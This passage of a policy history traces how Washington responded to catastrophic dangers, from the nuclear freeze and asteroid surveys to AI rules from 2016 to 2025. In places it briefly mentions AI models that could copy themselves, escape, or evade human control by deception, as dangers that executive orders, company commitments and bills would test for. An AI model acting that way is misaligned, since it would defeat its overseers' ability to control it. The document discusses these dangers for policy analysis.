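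Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, gave them a demand they could all support, a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons. She expected most Americans to agree with it. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it, as Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

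By 1982 the nuclear freeze campaign was one of the largest protest movements in American history. Close to a million people attended a rally in New York on 12 June. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate. Voters rejected it in one state and three localities. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed, almost the same as the year before.

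In an April 1982 poll, 74% favoured a freeze by both countries, but 56% had not yet formed an opinion of Reagan's own disarmament policies. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, takes this as a sign that people liked the idea of a freeze without being strongly committed to it. Peterson also suspects that the recession helped the movement, because voters resented military spending while unemployment was above 10%.

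In Congress, the freeze proposal lost most of its substance. On 5 August 1982 the House voted 204–202 to replace an immediate freeze with one that would begin only after both sides had made deep cuts, which was close to what Reagan wanted. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) remark in *Nuclear Freeze* that by then the argument was more about when to freeze than whether to.

The freeze had popular support, but the resolution the House passed in May 1983, by 278 to 149, was non-binding. A late amendment also cancelled any freeze that was not followed by reductions within a set time, NZPA-Reuter reported. The Republican Senate rejected a similar measure. According to Cortright, the campaign had planned to spend several years building local strength before seeking legislation, but sympathetic politicians acted before it was ready.

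The freeze movement's allies had more success with spending. In December 1982 Congress withheld money to build the first five MX missiles until the administration found an adequate way to base them. Cockburn and Ridgeway (*The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, 1983) credit the movement with this defeat and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. But lawmakers had separate doubts about the basing plans, so the movement was not the only cause.

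Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy. Wittner argues that it did. Senators announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and in April Reagan began to say publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Cortright, who also credits the movement, adds that members of Congress under pressure from freeze supporters demanded progress in the arms talks.

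Peterson points out that in 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, so his later talk of abolition need not have come from protesters. White House papers from 1982 show that aides treated the nuclear freeze as a threat to his re-election. They looked for ways to divide its religious supporters, for example by aligning Catholic bishops with Reagan on abortion. They did not consider adopting the freeze, and the arms build-up continued.

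Protest did influence one American proposal indirectly. Under the "zero option", NATO would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. A State Department official told a peace activist that the idea came from protesters' banners, according to History News Network. Peterson writes that the proposal's main backer, Richard Perle, expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the propaganda victory. Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted a similar deal, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating the missiles.

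There is fairly strong evidence that the movement changed Reagan's language, because the change came within weeks and the White House was plainly worried. The evidence that the movement produced the treaties is weaker, because they came years later, when the campaign had lost most of its force and the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted agreements.

Downs's cycle matches when attention to the freeze declined but does not explain why. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983, although public support had barely changed. Reagan had adopted some of the freeze movement's language, and then won re-election against a Democrat who endorsed the freeze. By then, voters who wanted a freeze could believe that the president was working on the problem.

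### Asteroids, 1992 to 2005

Asteroid policy began without a mass movement. A House committee asked NASA to study how to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, and the agency's workshop published its report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in January 1992. According to the report, an object more than one or two kilometres across could throw up enough dust to cool the planet and destroy harvests. At the rate of discovery at the time, astronomers would have needed more than a century to find nearly all the large ones.

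The report proposed six telescopes that would find over 90% of the threatening asteroids larger than a kilometre within two decades. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA expected the programme to cost close to $100 million over its first decade of operation. Other countries might pay half of that, which would leave the United States paying about $5 million a year. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that refining estimates of the hazard was worthwhile, especially because it was so cheap.

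Even so, nobody built the six-telescope network. The danger was enormous but very unlikely to strike in any given lifetime. A case study from the Southwest Research Institute (1999) describes how hard it was to get agencies to consider it alongside ordinary natural hazards.

In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, the first collision between two solar system bodies that anyone had observed. The impacts hurt nobody, but they fit the part of Birkland's definition that covers events revealing a possible greater harm. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short official history, says the comet gave significant impetus to the search for near-Earth objects. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of those at least a kilometre wide within ten years.

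Two films about objects threatening the Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, also came out in 1998. They may have helped, but Congress already had a plan in NASA's report, which had been available for six years. NASA had nearly reached the target by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and met it in 2010.

In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Meeting it required new telescopes, but for years the White House did not request the money and Congress did not provide it. The council judged the $4 million a year the country was spending on the search too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects*. After 20 years astronomers had found only 44% of these objects, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting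 Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. NASA is now building an infrared space telescope for the search and plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027.

### Conditions to test on AI

These cases suggest five conditions that might make federal action on a catastrophic danger more likely: someone officials trust explains the danger; a visible event makes it vivid; a workable proposal is ready; the remedy costs little, or political pressure is strong enough to overcome the cost; and no rival stands to gain if the United States holds back.

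| Episode | Trusted messenger | Visible event | Ready proposal | Main cost | Rival who could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Bomb project scientists | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Two competing bills | Military loses control | None | Law within a year |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Bomb project scientists | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Detailed plan, later altered | American monopoly, Soviet secrecy | Soviet Union | No agreement |
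| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Churches, former officials | None | Popular demand, no binding bill | Planned weapons | Soviet Union, if it cheated | Non-binding House vote, disputed influence |
| Kilometre-wide asteroids, 1998 | NASA and astronomers | Comet striking Jupiter | Costed survey | A few million dollars a year | None | Target met about two years late |
| 140-metre asteroids, 2005 | NASA and astronomers | None new | Target without funding | New telescopes | None | 44% found after 20 years |

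The most useful comparisons are between episodes that share most of their features. Both atomic episodes followed the same bombings and involved the same scientists. Congress could pass the domestic law alone, but the international plan needed the consent of a rival that was racing to build its own bomb. NASA argued for both asteroid searches. It completed the one it could do with modest equipment and fell far behind on the one that needed a large new budget.

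A policy can save money and still require the people who must agree to it to give up something they value. A nuclear freeze would have saved the Treasury a good deal. Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that it would affect at least $14.47 billion of the 1983 budget request for strategic forces, nearly 3,000 times the American share of the asteroid survey. But that money was for weapons that Reagan thought the country needed. He opposed a binding freeze, and none was adopted despite large majorities in favor, a vote by a third of the electorate and a historic rally.

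Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only five episodes, two of them from the same year. Washington also took some action in every case, so a fair test would need to include dangers that officials ignored, where trusted messengers and ready proposals may be just as common. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly note that a single large shock could have changed the outcome of the atomic case. They suggest learning more from how officials formed beliefs and made choices than from the outcome.

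AI also differs from these dangers in ways that make action harder. Private companies are developing it, and it already has great commercial value. The ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe are more theoretical than the obvious effects of a bomb. There is also no clear point at which better AI stops being useful, whereas a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate.

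If the conditions carry over to AI, Washington will probably adopt testing and reporting rules well before it limits development. A serious accident will probably lead to a law mainly if someone has already drafted one. Limits that China does not share will probably be the hardest to pass, even if polls show large majorities in favor. The conditions would therefore look much weaker as a guide to AI policy if the United States adopted a strict limit on its own, before any accident.

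## 2016 to 2023: from official doubt to the first executive order on frontier AI

### Official doubt in 2016

In autumn 2016 President Obama guest-edited an issue of *Wired*, whose editor asked him about people such as Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that AI might outrun human understanding. Obama said he had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry about hostile groups using AI to break into computer systems, according to an extract published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab said general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for, and Obama joked that someone should stay close to the power cord.

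Obama did not rule out the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about people losing control of advanced AI, quoted another part of the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In it, Obama saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He spoke of it arriving in three to five decades, if at all, which would leave the problem to a later generation.

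That October, the White House officially adopted much the same judgement in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, and expected it to be at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) repeated that line for a wider audience.

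The council's case rested partly on timing. Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote in the covering letter that human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years. But the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave it at least even odds by 2040, only 24 years away, and a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This evidence supported uncertainty about the timing more than it supported the letter's prediction.

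The council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified, dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and funding research on the longer-term ones. This argument is reasonable if the danger is distant, because the expertise will still be useful later. It fails once the danger is close enough to call for an expensive measure that officials would not otherwise take, such as limiting how fast companies develop AI.

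Few of the people the White House consulted pressed for more. It received 161 responses to a public request for information, and MIRI published a selection. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI misunderstood what AI is. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The main association of AI researchers, AAAI, blamed the alarm partly on prominent people from outside the field, but it still wanted public money for AI safety engineering and suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. A respondent from Boeing, however, wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the White House workshops that year put short-term concerns first, and that the computer scientist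 Oren Etzioni argued there was ample time to deal with general AI later.

MIRI nevertheless called the White House report very promising because it at least acknowledged the debate. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to a comparison between AI and mobile computing, and suspected that officials had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

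The council did recommend that agencies monitor progress towards general AI and that industry tell the government when important milestones were near, though reporting remained voluntary. It warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Its final report, in March 2021, was mostly about beating China. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work urged the country to "embrace the AI competition". They asked for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, new ways to train and recruit technologists, and a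 White House council on technological competitiveness.

Three research and advocacy groups worried about AI catastrophe, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, had made a joint submission to the commission in September 2020, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. The commission did address some possible causes of mass death. It recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and it wanted biosecurity to become a top priority, as HSToday reported. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, it also adopted, in some form, proposals for "tripwires" to keep automated command systems from escalating a conflict without human approval.

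These were dangers from people and armies using AI. The commission gave much less attention to the danger that an AI system might itself escape human control. Schmidt and Work do not mention it in their letter, and NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* lists more general AI last among five research frontiers, after topics such as running AI on small devices. The commission noted that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that wrote almost like humans, and it concluded that America had to move faster.

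In a January 2021 draft, the NSCAI remarked that without a spur such as a major war or a terrorist attack, change in national security would take strong leadership. This is close to Birkland's point about focusing events. The commission had no such event and little publicity. The national media largely ignored its final report, but senior officials read it closely and admired it, according to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. So by the time chatbots made AI a public issue, officials in Washington already had a well-developed view of it as a race.

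### The pause letter and the briefing room

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Anyone with a web browser could now try a system that wrote essays and computer code. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. The signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

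On 29 March MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *Time* that six months was far too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes him calling this "the obvious thing that would happen".

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at the White House, as recorded in its transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Jean-Pierre first pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022. When Doocy read out Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good", people in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too and complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?"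 She did not answer that question. She referred five times during the exchange to a "comprehensive process" and thanked him at the end for the drama. A reporter then apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist detained in Russia.

The laughter is weak evidence that officials did not take the danger seriously, though people who worry about AI often cite it as proof. Doocy was partly trying to get a laugh, and Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously. The exchange does show that the White House had no position on extinction for its spokeswoman to give. Around the same time, Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'* described the administration as silent on whether the federal government should regulate AI, while lawmakers of both parties were calling for it to act.

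Nobody paused because of the letter, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Some researchers who wanted regulation opposed the letter, arguing that it drew attention to hypothetical machines and away from harms that existing systems were causing.

### May to September 2023

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 4 May Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. President Biden dropped in and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

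On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recorded statement that ChatGPT had written and another program had read in a clone of his voice. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice on AI.

Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI system above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, also favoured a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress and pleading for regulation.

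The senators showed much less interest in extinction. Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. When Marcus later pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared most that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

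Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Representative Ted Lieu. Because the statement was so short, people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it, but it also proposed no policy for officials to adopt.

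On 21 July the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and eight more joined in September. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The dangers to test for included help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased model weights, share information about risks with each other and the government, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

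Most of the July promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. No law required the promises, and no official could delay a release if a company fell short. Breaking a public promise carried some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving consumers, but a company could avoid that risk by promising less next time.

In the Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, decided that members needed to learn about AI before they could legislate. He held nine closed-door "insight forums" between September and December. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September, with Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and representatives of labour and civil rights groups. Schumer said that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected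 that executives were meeting senators in private without facing hard questions. Also in September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for licensing advanced models, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI that year.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard what voice cloning could do. Reed added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, and that the film, whose villain is a rogue AI, gave him more to worry about. On this account, deception worried Biden at least as much as experts' arguments about extinction.

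The text, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the *Federal Register*, and the reporting rules for frontier developers take up about one page. Most of the text concerns other matters, such as workers, civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says concerns about wider social harms, including discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs, drove the order. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government rather than private companies.

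That page relied on the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

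In 2016, the White House set aside long-term fears of superintelligence. Seven years later, President Biden wrote loss of human control into a federal definition. The definition was based on what a particular model could do, so officials did not have to settle when superintelligence would arrive.

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department chose something better. The order measured computing power in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

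| What triggered a report | Threshold | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations | About five times outside estimates for GPT-4 |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | One thousandth of the general threshold |
| Having a large computing cluster in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations a second at full capacity | About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

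A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at full capacity, would take 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would take 29 days. Officials could therefore use the cluster rule to see where a frontier model might come from before anyone started training it.

The same cluster could reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes. That threshold was lower because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually far smaller than chatbots, so a limit designed for chatbots would have missed nearly all of them. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

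Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because more efficient methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date. By outside estimates, no general model released while the order was in force had clearly crossed 10²⁶ operations. But companies also had to report planned training, which included work the public had not yet seen.

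Developers had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Much of this overlapped with the companies' July commitments, so the order made parts of them legally binding.

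The order required companies to provide information, but it did not slow development. A company could start training without getting permission or waiting for anyone to read its report. It had to disclose the results of its tests but did not have to pass them. On a plain reading, a company that had run no tests for biological weapons had no such results to disclose. The order also aimed to speed AI up in some respects, for example by bringing foreign AI specialists to the United States.

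The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The legal basis for these rules was an existing national emergency over such attacks, as Biden explained to Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require developers to report. The department proposed detailed regulations on both subjects that year but had finished neither set when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The developers' reports were not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed any official decisions.

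### The AI Safety Institute

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known for measurement and technical standards, to write guidance on testing frontier models. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Harris announced in London that the department would set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute later became CAISI.

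Harris was in Britain for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In her speech she extended the word "existential" to cover present harms. If a faulty algorithm threw an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" This broader definition kept together a coalition in which civil rights groups and people worried about extinction often distrusted each other. It also meant that administration officials who supported "AI safety" were not necessarily concerned about catastrophe.

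No statute established the new institute, and it had no power to make a company hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain had started an equivalent with £100 million.

### How far the conditions were met

Of the five conditions drawn from the earlier cases, the presence of a trusted messenger had changed most since 2016. That year, AAAI could dismiss the warnings as coming largely from outsiders to the field. By mid-2023, Hinton and Bengio, who had shared computing's highest award for their work on AI, were giving the warnings, as were the heads of the leading companies. The executives were awkward messengers, since they were selling the product they warned about and might gain from rules that kept out smaller rivals. Other leading researchers,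 including Yann LeCun of Meta, thought the warnings of extinction were wrong.

There was no disaster. ChatGPT's release was sudden and made the technology vivid in a way that the NSCAI's report had not, but it killed nobody. It was more like the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 than like Hiroshima, and even the comet was a stronger warning, because it showed people the physical process they feared. People could see from ChatGPT that AI was improving quickly, but they still had to be persuaded that this could end in catastrophe. Reed's account suggests that fake images and cloned voices did more to alarm the president, and Blumenthal chose a cloned voice to alarm his colleagues.

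Officials had a workable plan for gathering information, with a statute to base it on, a standards agency to carry it out and a set of company promises to copy from. For slowing AI, they had a letter that asked for a six-month pause but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen afterward. The licensing ideas from Altman and from Blumenthal and Hawley were more developed than the pause and serious enough to discuss, but they were not yet a bill that Congress could pass.

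The remaining conditions, low cost and no advantage to a rival, also favoured disclosure. Reporting took some staff time at a handful of rich companies and gave China no advantage. A pause would have cost those companies a great deal, and the NSCAI had spent years persuading Washington that falling behind China was the main danger. Polls already showed that many Americans were uneasy about AI, but their unease had not put enough pressure on politicians to make them accept a large cost.

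The result is therefore what one would expect from the earlier cases. A simpler explanation, though, is that the president had the legal power to demand information but no clear power to stop a training run. That explains the order's limits better than it explains Congress's inaction, since Congress could have created a licensing system and had just heard the head of OpenAI ask for one.

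## 2024 and 2025: repeal, the race with China and the fight over state laws

In 2023 Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency to license AI. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then, much of Washington had also moved away from supporting such regulation.

### Why the opening closed

The Senate's AI forums led to a "roadmap", which Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024. They endorsed the NSCAI's target of at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, but left Senate committees to work out any safety rules. In July the Commerce Committee approved a bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law, but the full Senate never voted on it.

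Some of the strongest opposition to regulation came from investors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm backs many AI start-ups, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing Biden's technology policies as a reason. They argued that heavy rules would protect the largest companies, which can afford compliance lawyers, and would discourage developers from publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model, so holding developers responsible for later misuse would affect open models most.

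Republicans promised in their platform that month to repeal Biden's AI order, which they called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. AI was a minor issue in the campaign, so Trump's victory is weak evidence of what voters thought of the order.

On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and coding. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Outside observers who spoke to The Hill that summer generally agreed that the race with China was intense and important to win.

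Downs's attention cycle fits these two years better than explanations based on DeepSeek or the election. Officials had been alarmed in 2023, but no disaster followed, and companies and investors then spelled out what regulation would cost them. Republicans had promised the repeal six months before DeepSeek could have influenced it, and Congress passed nothing in 2024 even though Democrats still held the Senate and the White House.

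### The repeal and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of his inauguration. It was one of 78 presidential actions he cancelled in a single order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In it, he accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but gave no reason specific to AI. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, his team had signalled the repeal during the transition because it was concerned that Biden's order stifled innovation.

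The federal duty to report large training runs had lasted less than 15 months. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to impose the duty again. Three days after the repeal, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to identify all agency actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

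In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris at a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," he said (CyberScoop, 2025), adding that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He also said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation would prevent a new industrial revolution.

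More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). Both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. The refusal is only limited evidence of the US position on catastrophic risk, because the Paris text was mostly about access, ethics, sustainability and human rights. Vance also said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

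In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute as CAISI. The change removed the word "safety" from the name but kept much of the testing. Lutnick told CAISI to be the industry's main point of contact for government testing and to evaluate models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026).

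### What the AI Action Plan kept

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. In the introduction, three senior officials compared AI to the space race and called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win. They promised to remove "onerous regulation". They also wrote that the government must stop criminals and adversaries from misusing or stealing advanced AI and monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks".

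Several of the plan's recommendations deal with possible causes of catastrophe. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to the plan's text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), American models are the most advanced, so dangers found in them probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have, which would make testing useful for competing with those adversaries.

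The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead work on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. The officials admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, where lives depend on systems being predictable.

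The firmest measure would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen might still need to order its genetic material, so screening could work even if every safeguard in the AI model failed. But the rule would not cover buyers without federal funding.

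Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, particularly welcomed the section on testing frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* called the testing provision critical and noted that Biden's national security memorandum on AI contained a similar one.

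Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model included weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The plan's testing covered the first two but not the third, although DARPA's research on control could help with that. Under the plan, developers would not have to report a training run or submit a model for evaluation, and no official could delay a release.

### Two proposals for stronger federal powers

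Some members of Congress wanted much more. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) published a framework for preventing extreme risks from AI. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and mainly covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The four senators proposed controls at three stages. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have to notify a federal body before training, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft. They would also need a licence before release, which could restrict a riskier model to vetted customers or allow a safer one to be released with open weights.

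In December 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned these ideas into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. The bill died two weeks later, when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which has long done classified work on nuclear weapons. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

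Hawley and Blumenthal included loss of control among the dangers to test for. Their bill would also make the Energy Secretary draw up options for Congress on preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The Commerce Committee did not vote on it in 2025, and the bill had not become law by December 2026.

In 2023 supporters of licensing had only outlines to offer. By late 2025 they had two bipartisan bills, so a lack of drafted proposals no longer explains why Congress did nothing. But there had still been no disaster to draw attention to the bills, and the industry and the White House were moving away from licensing.

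### Whether states could stand in for Washington

California tried first, with State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks.

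OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter because of its implications for national security, although Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill. After Wiener accepted amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill. Several Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

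Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says his concern was that the bill was too broadly written and insufficiently based on risk.

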